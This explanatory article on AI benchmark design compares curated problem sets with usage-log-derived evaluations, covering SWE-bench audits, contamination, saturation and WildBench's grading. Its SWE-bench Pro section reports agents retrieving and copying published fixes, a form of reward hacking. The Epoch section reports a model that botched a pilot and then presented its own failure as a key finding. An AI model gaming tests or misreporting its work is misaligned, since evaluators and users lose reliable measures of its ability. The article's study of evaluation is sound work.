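# Building AI Evaluations from Real Usage Logs Instead of Curated Problem Sets

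## Two ways to choose what an AI model is tested on

An AI evaluation tests an AI system by giving it an input and scoring the output according to a rule. A benchmark is an evaluation whose material researchers have fixed, and usually published, so that anyone can compare different models' scores on it. Nobody can test a model on every request it will receive, so a benchmark stands in for those requests. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that a benchmark's value depends on whether its examples capture enough of the structure of real use to predict how a system will perform there.

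Experts can write a test's examples themselves or select them from material such as exams and mathematics contests. The result is a *curated evaluation*. The examples can also come from a *usage log*, the stored record of what users asked a deployed AI system and what it did in reply. A test whose items are taken from usage logs, word for word or rewritten, is a *usage-derived evaluation*. Curated evaluations still dominate the field, and the choice between the two can determine which model scores highest.

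### The parts of a benchmark

Every benchmark has a set of items, a way of running the model on them, a scoring rule, and an aggregate, which is a single number that summarizes the scores. In GSM8K, each item is a grade-school math word problem. The model writes a short answer, a program checks whether it matches the stored answer, and the aggregate is the percentage of matches.

How a model is run matters more than it used to, because many tests now concern agents, which are models that work through a task over many steps by calling tools such as a web browser. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls the software that lets a model act this way an "agent harness", and points out that a test of an agent evaluates the model and harness together. Two laboratories with different harnesses can therefore get different scores for the same model on the same items.

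Testers can also choose how to combine results into a score. Outputs vary from run to run, so testers often give a model several trials at each task. Suppose an agent has a 75% chance of success in each independent trial. The chance that it succeeds in all three of three trials is 0.75³, or about 42%, which matters to a company that puts the agent in front of customers. A programmer who can throw away failed attempts cares about the chance of at least one success in three, which is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%.

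### Experts, real artefacts and logs

Expert-written items are attractive because the writer knows the answer. Brueckner, Patel and colleagues (2026) attribute the exam-like form of most scientific benchmarks to the need for tasks that can be scored in *K-Bench*, a test of AI agents on requests from scientists. They observe that real requests often specify the goal only partly, may come with files attached, and typically lack a validated answer.

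Some tests fall between exam questions and usage logs. They use real artefacts, meaning things people produced or paid for in their work without asking an AI for them. SWE-bench Verified has an agent repair software faults reported on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. SWE-Lancer, from OpenAI, consists of more than 1,400 software jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, worth over $1 million in payments. In some items, the model must pick the best of several technical proposals. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) explains that the original hiring manager's choice serves as the answer key for these items. The *Remote Labor Index* (2025) extends the approach beyond software, with 240 freelance projects in 23 fields.

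In tests like these, graders can compare the AI's work with the original outcome, and the payments show that somebody wanted the work. But the tests don't record what people ask AI systems to do. A client who hires a freelancer has reason to write a full brief, whereas a chatbot user may type half a sentence and refine it afterwards. The Remote Labor Index can measure how much freelance work AI could take over, but not how well AI handles the requests it already receives.

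Usage logs contain those requests, and public collections such as WildChat, which has around a million conversations, give outside researchers access to them. Search researchers built datasets from logs before chatbot researchers did. *MS MARCO* (Bajaj, Campos and colleagues, 2016) sampled about a million questions from the query logs of Microsoft's search engine Bing, typing errors included. *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues) used Google queries, but kept only those of eight words or more that several users had issued within a short period. Builders who start from real queries therefore still choose which ones to include.

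### Grading by program and by model

Test builders can grade exam questions with an answer key, but tasks with no single right wording need another grader, and people are slow and expensive. A *verifier* is a program that automatically checks whether a system has completed a task. SWE-bench Verified uses a suite of software tests, and a solution passes only if it fixes the tests that were failing and breaks none of the others. Verifiers are cheap and consistent, but they reject good work that their builders did not foresee. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task in τ2-bench, a simulated customer-service test, because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that gave the customer a better solution than the expected one.

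An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades another model's output against instructions or a rubric, which is a written set of criteria for a good answer. It can grade essays and advice, which make up much of a usage log, but how far its scores can be trusted has to be tested. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, from July 2026, describes an attempt to replace the human evaluators of the Remote Labor Index, who decide whether an AI's work is at least as good as the professional's. The Center tuned an LLM judge on four earlier systems until its overall pass rate matched the human figure of 3.3%, and then applied it to two newer models. The judge passed 17.9% of the projects by GPT-5.5 and 18.8% of those by Claude Opus 4.8, while human evaluators passed 6.3% and 8.3%. Its ranking of the models still agreed closely with the human one, with a rank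 correlation of 0.90 on a scale where 1 means the same order. That figure is uncertain because only a handful of models were ranked, but it suggests that a judge can rank models correctly even when its pass rates are far from the human ones.

The grader also affects which requests stay in the test. Brueckner and colleagues note that if a log-based test relies on verifiers, it can keep a request only when someone can write a verifier for it. With an LLM judge, the builders can keep the requests as they came, but every score then depends on the judge.

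### Why the mix of items matters

*Representativeness* is how closely the mix of test items matches the mix of requests from a specific group of users. The group must be specified because a test that represents programmers at one company may not represent anyone else.

Two hypothetical models are tested only on mathematics problems and requests to edit a text. Model A is strong at mathematics and weak at editing, while model B is more even across the two.

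| | Maths | Editing | Overall, 80% maths items | Overall, 10% maths items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 50% | 82% | 54% |
| Model B | 70% | 75% | 71% | 74.5% |

If w is the share of maths items, A's overall score is 90w + 50(1 − w) and B's is 70w + 75(1 − w). The two tie when w is 5/9, or about 56%. A scores higher when the share is above that and B when it is below, although neither model has changed and every individual grade is correct.

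The right mix of test questions depends on who will use the model. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that practical guidance, information seeking and writing account for nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations, and that programming has a relatively small share. A test made up mostly of contest mathematics and code is a doubtful guide to how well a model will serve these users, though it may suit a buyer who wants a model for engineering. Sampling from real traffic also has a drawback, because a request that comes up once in a million conversations will almost certainly be missing from a sample of a thousand, even if a bad answer to it could lead to someone's death. Harms that are too rare for an ordinary sample but too severe to ignore are called *tail risks*.

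A test can also be unrepresentative within a single subject. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) gives the example of AIME, an American mathematics contest that students take without a calculator. Its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a good score did not predict how well the language models of the time would handle larger numbers.

### What a score means and what it predicts

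A test has *construct validity* if it measures the ability it is said to measure. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers have to infer traits such as personality from people's answers. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Study identifies weaknesses in how AI systems are evaluated* (2025) uses medical exams as an example. A model may do well on multiple-choice questions written for doctors, but passing exams is a small part of what doctors do, so a high score does not show that the model has a doctor's expertise.

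Construct validity can be checked statistically. Benchmarks that measure the same ability should rank models in a similar order, and benchmarks that measure different abilities should agree less. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that the rankings often did not follow this pattern. Their clearest case is BBQ, a set of questions meant to reveal social bias. Models' accuracy rankings on BBQ were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than to their rankings on other bias tests, which suggests that BBQ mainly measures reasoning. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report when they release a model. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that weak agreement alone does not prove a test invalid, since two benchmarks may define the same concept in different but equally reasonable ways.

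*Predictive validity* is how well a test result predicts what people later observe in real use. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) proposes measuring it as the correlation between how systems rank on the test and how they rank on tasks outside it. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Gevers and Daelemans (2026) similarly examined whether 23 freely downloadable models' scores on four established tests of common sense predict their performance on eight other tasks that need unstated everyday knowledge, such as working out what another person falsely believes. After accounting for model size and general ability, the scores consistently improved predictions for only a small subset of the eight tasks, and sarcasm was among those they predicted poorly. Revised versions of the four tests, two with problematic items removed and two with reworded items, predicted no better. The eight tasks were themselves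 curated tests, some with fewer than a hundred items, so the study did not test how well the scores predict performance in real use.

Evidence from deployment is more scattered. *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented cases in education, healthcare and software engineering, and finds that systems with strong benchmark scores often were not reliably useful. The cases were selected, so they cannot show how common such failures are. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a medical study of more than 300,000 real interactions, in which models that scored well on benchmarks still gave clinically unsafe or ambiguous responses.

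### Contamination and saturation

Tests can lose their value over time through *contamination*, which occurs when test items or their answers reach a model through its training data or during the test, so that a right answer may reflect memory. GSM8K is probably contaminated. Bean and colleagues point to significant drops in performance when researchers tested models on newly written problems of the same kind. A private usage log isn't on the open web, but the company that holds it may train on it.

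A test is *saturated* when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measure saturation in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They calculate R by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the statistical error expected in that gap. Their saturation index, exp(−R²), approaches 1 as the gap shrinks relative to that error. On a 400-item test where the top five models score between 90% and 92%, the index is about 0.95.

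By this measure, 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks had high or very high saturation, meaning an index of at least 0.7. The count depends on a debatable choice by Akhtar and colleagues, who calculate the error as if a test of n items had only √n, to keep very large tests from dominating the results. If all 400 items in the example are counted, its index falls to about 0.38. Counting every item leaves the ranking of benchmarks by saturation fairly stable, but moves more than four-fifths of them to a different saturation band.

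Keeping the test items private made no detectable difference to saturation, though only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. Expert-curated tests appeared to saturate more slowly than others of comparable age, which is a point in favour of curation.

### The review of 445 benchmarks

*Measuring what Matters* is the broadest survey of how researchers build such tests. Bean and colleagues searched the proceedings of six leading machine learning and language processing conferences up to 2024, and 29 expert reviewers coded the 445 benchmark papers that met their criteria. The most common source of items was the builders' own writing, which 43.3% of the benchmarks used at least in part. Items came from existing benchmarks in 42.6% and from human exams or other existing sources in 38.2%, and many benchmarks used more than one type of source. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. Only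 16.0% applied uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models, so some of the reported differences could be due to chance.

About half of the papers (53.4%) offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. Far fewer compared their results with a more realistic setting. The main text gives their share as 31.2%, but the appendix lists only 23 papers that made such a comparison, 119 with a benchmark that the reviewers judged realistic in itself, and 308 with neither. The 31.2% appears to combine the first two groups, which would mean that only about one paper in twenty made the comparison.

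These figures involve a good deal of judgement. When two reviewers coded the same paper, their agreement was moderate (0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, and everything published since 2024, which includes much of the work on usage-derived evaluation. It does show that researchers seldom tested the link between benchmark and practice, and a benchmark built from usage logs still needs that test.

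The same questions apply to any evaluation, however its builders chose the items. Whose requests does it contain, and whose are missing? Who or what grades the answers, and how often would a competent person disagree with the grades? What keeps the items out of the next model's training data? Did the people who typed the requests agree to have them used this way? If a model scores well, what can people expect of it after release, including harmful behaviour that a small sample would miss?

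## Contest problems and SWE-bench Verified: strengths, contamination and saturation

### The case for curated tests

Every answer on the AIME is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can mark a paper at almost no cost, and any two testers will agree on its score. GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A) consists of multiple-choice science questions that experts wrote to be hard even for people with a search engine. It also has an answer key, which few requests in a usage log have.

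Curated tests also let outsiders compare companies. Each developer holds its own users' logs, so a score on one company's traffic can't be compared directly with a score on another's. With a public test, anyone can run every model on the same items under the same conditions. The Center for AI Safety does this with coding agents in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. It runs every model in the same harness, which works only through a command line, instead of using the harnesses that developers tune for their own models.

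Experts can set problems harder than anything users currently ask for. People tend to stop asking an AI system for things it does badly, so a usage log reflects both what people want and what current models can do. A test built only from logs may miss abilities that the next model will have but nobody has thought to request yet.

This matters most for dangerous abilities. Few users ask a chatbot to break into a web browser, but a developer would want to know whether it could before somebody tried. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report a controlled test by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. GLM 5.3, a model anyone can download, built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each, by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A random sample of ordinary conversations would almost certainly not have revealed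 this ability. Developers use coding tests for a similar purpose. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes autonomous software engineering as a key component of the "Medium" level of autonomy risk in the company's safety framework.

### Saturation in practice

A curated test keeps these advantages only while models still get some of the items wrong. AIME 2025 has 30 problems, split across two papers. For a model that would solve 90% of such problems in the long run, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 30), or about 5.5 percentage points. Once several models score above 90%, their scores barely separate them. Rerunning the test helps little because much of the uncertainty comes from having so few problems.

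*Intelligence Benchmarking*, the published method of the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, now lists AIME 2025 and GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, as legacy evaluations. It also lists MATH-500 (competition mathematics), MMLU-Pro (multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects) and LiveCodeBench (programming contests). None of them counts towards the firm's current Intelligence Index. Legacy status does not always mean saturation, because the list also includes old versions of tests that the index still uses in newer form. Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, is on the list as version 2.1 and in the index as version 4.0. The index now combines nine tests, five of which have private items. The firm uses a hard subset of the problem set CritPt, 40 problems out of 70.

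Newer tests can saturate as well. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a collection of advanced mathematics problems. The model also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

Saturation is a particular problem in tests of dangerous abilities. While models fail such a test, a developer has some grounds to argue that they lack the ability. Once a model answers every item correctly, the developer knows only that it can do at least what the hardest items require, and needs a harder test to find its limit.

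### How testers detect contamination

A model can also score high because it has memorized the problems. The most direct check is to write new problems that match the old ones in kind and difficulty, as researchers did for the school arithmetic in GSM8K. If the new problems turn out to be harder, every model's score should fall by a similar amount, so models whose scores fall much further than the others' had probably seen the old problems.

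It is hard to match the difficulty of a new test to that of an old one. Epoch AI researchers had models play Slay the Spire, a strategy video game that came out nearly a decade ago and has been discussed at length online. To find out how much prior knowledge mattered, they also tested models on the sequel, which came out in 2026. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GPT-6 Astra won 17% of runs at the original's hardest setting and 35% at the sequel's. The higher score on the sequel doesn't show that familiarity was no help, because the sequel's hardest setting is easier. Top human players win an estimated 85% of runs in the original and about 95% in the sequel. Mantell and Stewart conclude only that the models' scores on the old game did not come solely from prior knowledge.

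An easier check for contamination is to compare a model's scores on problems published before and after its training data ends. AIME's organisers set new papers every year, and a model whose training data ended in 2024 cannot have seen the 2025 problems. If its score drops sharply between the last contest before the cutoff and the first one after it, memorisation is a likely explanation. LiveCodeBench applies the same idea to programming contests. The check requires a reliable cutoff date and a continuing supply of new problems, because this year's problems can enter next year's training data. Contests also vary in difficulty from year to year, and with 30 problems a moderate drop could be due to chance.

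Testers can also try to get a model to reproduce the answers by giving it a small part of an item, such as its identification number, and checking whether it supplies details it could not have worked out. If it does, that is strong evidence that the model has seen the material, but a failure proves little, because a model may have learned something from an item without being able to recite it. OpenAI used this method on SWE-bench Verified, which was a standard measure of progress in AI programming for about a year and a half.

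### From GitHub issue to test item

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, draws on 12 open-source projects written in Python. In such projects, a user reports a fault or requests a feature in a post called an issue. A developer then submits a pull request, a proposed set of changes to the code, usually with tests that check the changes.

Each item in SWE-bench Verified pairs a resolved issue with the code as it was before the fix. The model receives both and must write its own fix without seeing the tests. A program then applies the model's changes and runs the original developers' tests to check the fix.

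This is an efficient way to turn real work into test items, but the developers wrote their tests to check one particular fix. Correct solutions failed some of the tests, and some issues were too vague to show which solution the tests required. Other results depended on details of the computer's setup. To remove such items, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers independently reviewing each one. The 500 that remained became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

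### The 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified

By early 2026 progress on SWE-bench Verified had slowed, with the best score rising from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported.

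The engineers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems. In 35.5%, the tests required details that the issue never mentioned. For example, one issue requests that a diagram tool read Python's type annotations. The tests try to load a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never names, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the issue didn't describe. One of these problems comes from a pull request that fixed three issues in a mathematics library. The model is given only one of the issues, but the tests cover all three. A further 5.1% had other faults.

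OpenAI audited only problems that o3 had trouble with, where unfair tests were most likely to turn up, so the 59.4% figure applies only to that subset. The 59.4% amounts to 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve any of those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest honest score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time. The benchmark may therefore have been nearly saturated at scores well below 100%.

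Some models knew details that the task descriptions left out. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that the web framework Django had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, which is recorded in Django's release notes. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points on the 500-task test, about as much as the best score had risen in six months. Memory may not explain all 31 successes, but the example shows how the test's two weaknesses combine. When tests require an unstated detail, a model that remembers the original fix has an advantage over one that only programs well.

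OpenAI then looked for memorised answers across the benchmark. It gave GPT-5 the full details of each task and up to 15 turns to elicit memorised content from GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. One LLM judge rated how much task-specific information each reply contained. When it rated a case as strong contamination, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models reproduced either the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks.

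Some of the published examples are stronger evidence of contamination than others. GPT-5.2 wrote out the correct fix for a login function, but only after GPT-5 had quoted most of the issue's title, which hinted broadly at the solution. Claude Opus 4.5's reply is harder to explain without memory, because it quoted a programmer's comment word for word and the wording could not be deduced. Gemini 3 Flash received only a task's ID and returned details of both the issue and the fix. OpenAI does not report how many of the 500 tasks showed strong contamination, so the probe shows that all three models were contaminated but not how much this raised their scores. It also doesn't imply that any company cheated, since developers commonly train on public code.

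Ofir Press (2026), one of SWE-bench's creators, argues that public source material does not make such tests invalid. Press points out that models scored close to zero at first, although the fixes were already public, so they had not simply memorised the answers. That is a good argument about the early models, but OpenAI's examples come from later ones.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and urged other developers to do the same. Epoch AI now labels the test "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page. Epoch runs only the 484 of 500 tasks that it has validated on its own computers, so two organisations' scores may not cover the same items even on a fixed public test.

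### SWE-bench Pro and published fixes

OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, a similar benchmark from Scale AI with 731 public tasks in four programming languages. OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

A model that has not memorised a fix may still look it up during the test. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes how Cursor, which sells an AI code editor, investigated how often this happens. An LLM judge read the records of 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. In 57% of them, the agent found the published fix or the corrected file on the web and copied it almost exactly. In another 9%, it found the fix in the project's version history, which came with the task and included changes made after the bug report. On a related benchmark,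 one agent could not reproduce a bug because the installed copy of the program was too new. It concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and started searching for the fix instead of writing one.

Cursor then repeated the test with the later history removed and internet access limited to downloads of standard software packages. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and that of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. The older Claude Opus 4.6 lost less than one point.

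The score fell by only 14 points, even though Jain's judge found that 63% of Opus 4.8's successful runs, or about 55% of all tasks, had retrieved the fix. The model could apparently have solved most of those tasks without help. Some of the drop may reflect the loss of legitimate help, since programmers ordinarily look up documentation. Jain adds that the size of the drop depends on the prompt, and that agents searched for fixes more often when Cursor told them to keep working without stopping. SWE-bench's maintainers have since removed the later history from the files that agents receive.

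The restrictions also changed the order of the models. Cursor published results for 18 combinations of model and effort setting on SWE-bench Multilingual, a related test that covers several programming languages. Four of them show how much the ranking moved:

| Model and effort setting | Open access | Restricted access | Rank, open | Rank, restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 1 | 1 |
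| Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 9 | 18 |
| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 10 | 11 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 15 | 8 |

Cursor has a commercial interest in the subject because it promotes its own benchmark, built from code that is not public. But its results are more credible because its own model dropped from the middle of the table to last place.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a further problem with SWE-bench Pro, estimating that about 30% of its tasks are broken. OpenAI examined the tasks after the best score on the public ones rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks as suspicious. AI agents then investigated these, with a researcher making the final decision, and five engineers separately reviewed each one. OpenAI based its estimate on the agent-assisted review, which found 200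 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark), and the engineers' review, which found 249 (34.1%).

If every broken task were impossible to pass, no model could score much above 70%. Some broken tasks instead have tests so incomplete that a partial fix passes. The engineers gave this as the most common fault for 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice the share the agents found. Copying may also help explain the high scores, because an agent that finds the published fix also finds the unstated details that an overly strict test requires.

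OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and attributes many of the benchmark's faults to the source material. Developers write issues and pull requests for one another, often over a long exchange, and the description, code and tests do not always form a self-contained task. Builders of log-based coding tests such as Harvest face a similar difficulty, because a user's coding session was not written as a test either.

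The two companies propose different remedies. Cursor prefers tasks from private code, which agents cannot look up. OpenAI wants experienced developers to write new problems specifically for testing, which means more curation. It cites its own GDPval as a model, where professionals write the tasks in private and trained reviewers grade the results. OpenAI concedes that this approach takes a lot of resources. The approach also loses the cheap automatic scoring that made curated tests attractive.

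### What a tie on curated tests can hide

Even with better items, two models can have almost the same average across many curated tests and still differ in important ways. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee reports overall scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale. Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics but scored 164 on software engineering, below Fable's 167. Someone choosing a programming assistant by the overall score would have picked the model that did worse on programming tests.

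Bogaart and colleagues report that Claude Fable 5.2 reached a record 174 on the index in November 2026 and that GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same. The gap was larger on tasks that Epoch's own staff carry out. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports results on these tasks for the two models and four others, none of which met the standard that Epoch expects of its employees. Graded by hand against that standard, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2.

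The study continued one from October, whose design Mantell and Stewart summarise. In the October study, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

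In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) score work by the share of rubric items it satisfies, and they explain that only a score of 100% would mean Epoch could hand over the task. A model that scores 65% is not necessarily 65% of the way there, because it may have satisfied the easier items. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment, it limited the length of the tested models' output so tightly that 22% of the runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A human researcher would have to notice the mistake and redo the work, however many other rubric items the report satisfied.

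Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark scores are higher than this kind of performance would suggest. Benchmark builders favour tasks that are easy to grade, and often design them to compare models with earlier AI systems rather than with human work. Developers also sometimes train their models to do well on the tests. In the October round, models did better on well-defined work such as coding and data analysis than on open-ended work that needed judgement, which fits the first explanation.

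The 17-point gap is hard to interpret because the test has only 11 tasks. In a simple average, each task counts for about nine points, so the gap could come from two tasks that one model completed fully and the other failed entirely. In October the two models' predecessors, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, had tied at 65%. The difference a month later could reflect a real improvement in Claude, a few tasks that happened to suit it, or both. Epoch also removed a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably at the first attempt. Removing tasks that AI can already do keeps the test from saturating, but it also lowers the average score.

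Epoch took these tasks from its own work rather than from usage logs. Like the Remote Labor Index, the study therefore provides evidence about which jobs AI could take over, not about how well AI handles the requests it already receives.

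## WildBench: 1,024 tasks from a million chat logs

Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and the University of Washington released WildBench, an evaluation built from real chat logs, in 2024. *WildBench* (Lin, Deng et al., 2024) explains that existing tests of open-ended answers were too easy and too narrow. For example, AlpacaEval, a widely used test at the time, asked for the capital of Australia, and more than 20 of its 805 tasks were about recipes.

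### The WildChat logs

The tasks come from WildChat (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of conversations with a free chatbot. The researchers put the chatbot on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, and visitors agreed to share their transcripts in return for access. Between April 2023 and May 2024 the researchers collected 1,054,528 conversations from 204,736 IP addresses. The number of people is unknown, because people can share an address and one person can use several.

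These users were not typical of the public. Zhao and colleagues expect that most had some connection to information technology, given where the chatbot was hosted. They also expect that the chatbot's anonymity attracted people who wanted to discuss things they would avoid on a site that requires an account. About a quarter of the IP addresses were in Russia or China, where OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT. Less than half of the public transcripts (478,498 of 1,039,785) are in English, according to *Invisible failures in human-AI interactions* (2026).

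Zhao and colleagues classified a sample of English conversations and found that 61.9% were requests for creative writing or help with writing, while 6.7% were about coding. *WildVis* (2024), which presents a tool for mapping chat logs by topic, also shows a distinct cluster of requests for prompts to use in the image generator Midjourney.

### From a million conversations to 1,024 tasks

Lin and colleagues first filtered the logs automatically. They removed requests shorter than 10 tokens or longer than 3,000 (a token is a word or part of a word), conversations of more than five turns, toxic conversations, and anything not in English. They also discarded near-duplicates, which they found by comparing the requests' meanings numerically. They kept only the last conversation from each device so that a few heavy users could not dominate the test.

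Three models, GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus, then rated the difficulty of each remaining request on a five-point scale. WildBench removed requests that all three rated "easy" or "very easy". The models predicted difficulty from the knowledge and reasoning that a request seemed to need, so the filter would have removed requests that look easy but that models often get wrong.

Lin and colleagues drew 1,500 tasks at random from the rest, aiming for a mix of categories similar to the original logs. GPT-4-Turbo summarised what each user wanted, and human reviewers used the summaries to remove requests that made no sense. The final test has 1,024 tasks.

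The WildChat team held back 14,743 conversations from the public dataset for WildBench, so that developers who train models on WildChat don't accidentally train them on the test. This protection against contamination is only partial, because Ai2 also published a subset of the tasks so that others could reproduce the results.

### How WildBench grades an answer

One task comes from a conversation in which a user wanted a spreadsheet formula to find the last entry in a sheet called "Requisition" that matched the value in cell B1, and to return the value from column B of that row. The chatbot's formula did not find the last entry. When the user reported this, the chatbot gave the same formula again. In a third message, the user pointed out the repetition and asked for an alternative.

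WildBench gives the tested model the conversation through that third message, and the model writes the next reply. A logged conversation cut off after a chosen user message is called a *conversation prefix*. Including the earlier messages makes the task harder and more realistic, since the model has to identify which formula has already failed.

Each task has a checklist of five to ten questions instead of an answer key. GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus drafted the checklists, and people reviewed them. Lin and colleagues give two of the questions for the spreadsheet task: does the new formula find the last match and return the corresponding value, and is it valid in programs such as Excel or Google Sheets? The LLM judge, GPT-4-Turbo, reads the conversation, the checklist and the reply, but does not run the formula.

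The judge can grade in two ways. For *WB-Score*, it notes the reply's strengths and weaknesses and gives a grade S from 1 to 10, where 5 is borderline acceptable. WildBench rescales the grade as 2(S − 5), so an 8 becomes 6, and averages the results over all tasks. The published leaderboard appears to multiply this average by ten. GPT-4o, the top model in June 2024, scored 65.3, which corresponds to an average grade of about 8.3.

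For *WB-Reward*, the judge compares the reply with those of three baseline models: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and the much weaker Llama 2 70B. A reply earns 1 point if it is much better than the baseline's, 0.5 if it is slightly better and 0 for a tie, with matching negative points if it is worse. If a model's spreadsheet answer is slightly better than the first two baselines' and much better than Llama 2's, its reward is (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or about 0.67.

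LLM judges tend to prefer longer answers, so Lin and colleagues added a length penalty. A slight win becomes a tie if the winning answer is more than K characters longer than the other. The penalty never applies to answers that the judge calls much better. If K is 500 and the spreadsheet answer is 700 characters longer than GPT-4-Turbo's but about as long as Haiku's, its win over GPT-4-Turbo becomes a tie and its reward falls to (0 + 0.5 + 1) / 3, or 0.5.

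GPT-4-Turbo helped rate the difficulty of the tasks and write the checklists, is both judge and baseline, and came second among the 40 models tested. As a judge, it may score its own responses too highly. Lin and colleagues also tried Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large as judges and found that the ranking barely changed. This makes a strong bias towards GPT-4-Turbo unlikely, but it doesn't rule out biases that all three judges share.

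### A ranking that WildBench reversed

On AlpacaEval, a small model had beaten a much larger one. Researchers had tuned Meta's Llama 3 8B with a method called SimPO, and the result scored 44.7% against 34.4% for Llama 3 70B. On WildBench the larger model won. The September 2024 leaderboard breaks down their WB-Scores by type of task:

| | Information seeking | Creative tasks | Reasoning and planning | Coding | Maths and data |
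|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 52.3 | 54.3 | 50.1 | 44.7 | 42.1 |
| Llama 3 8B with SimPO | 47.9 | 50.6 | 40.9 | 31.8 | 24.0 |

The small model comes close on information seeking and creative tasks, but is far behind on coding and mathematics, which make up only 6% and 3% of AlpacaEval. Lin and colleagues attribute the reversal to AlpacaEval's choice of tasks and to weaknesses in how it prompts its judge. The judging probably matters a good deal, because the small model trails in all five categories, and no reweighting of them would put it ahead.

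### What the 0.98 correlation covers

Lin and colleagues checked WildBench against Chatbot Arena's May 2024 ratings for hard English prompts. Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The correlation with these ratings was 0.98 for WB-Reward and 0.95 for WB-Score.

Those figures cover only six models. Lin and colleagues took the top six of the 14 models that had scores on every benchmark in the comparison, a requirement that excluded GPT-4o. They do not name the six, but calculating from their published scores gives the same two correlations for the six models with the highest Arena ratings: GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 70B, Claude 3 Sonnet, Mistral Large and Llama 3 8B.

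With only six models, replacing one can change the correlation a lot. Llama 3 8B made the top six with an Arena rating of 1144, and Qwen1.5-72B just missed it with 1143. If Qwen replaces Llama, the correlation for WB-Reward falls from 0.98 to about 0.90. Across all 14 models it is 0.97, but these range from Gemma 2B to GPT-4-Turbo, and such wide differences are easy to detect. Even AlpacaEval reaches 0.95 on the same 14.

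The length penalty and the checklists each add little to the agreement. The length penalty leaves the correlation for the top six models unchanged and raises the correlation for 14 models by 0.003. Lin and colleagues report that the checklists raise WB-Score's correlation across all models from 0.905 to 0.925, although their main results give 0.940 for what seems to be the same quantity.

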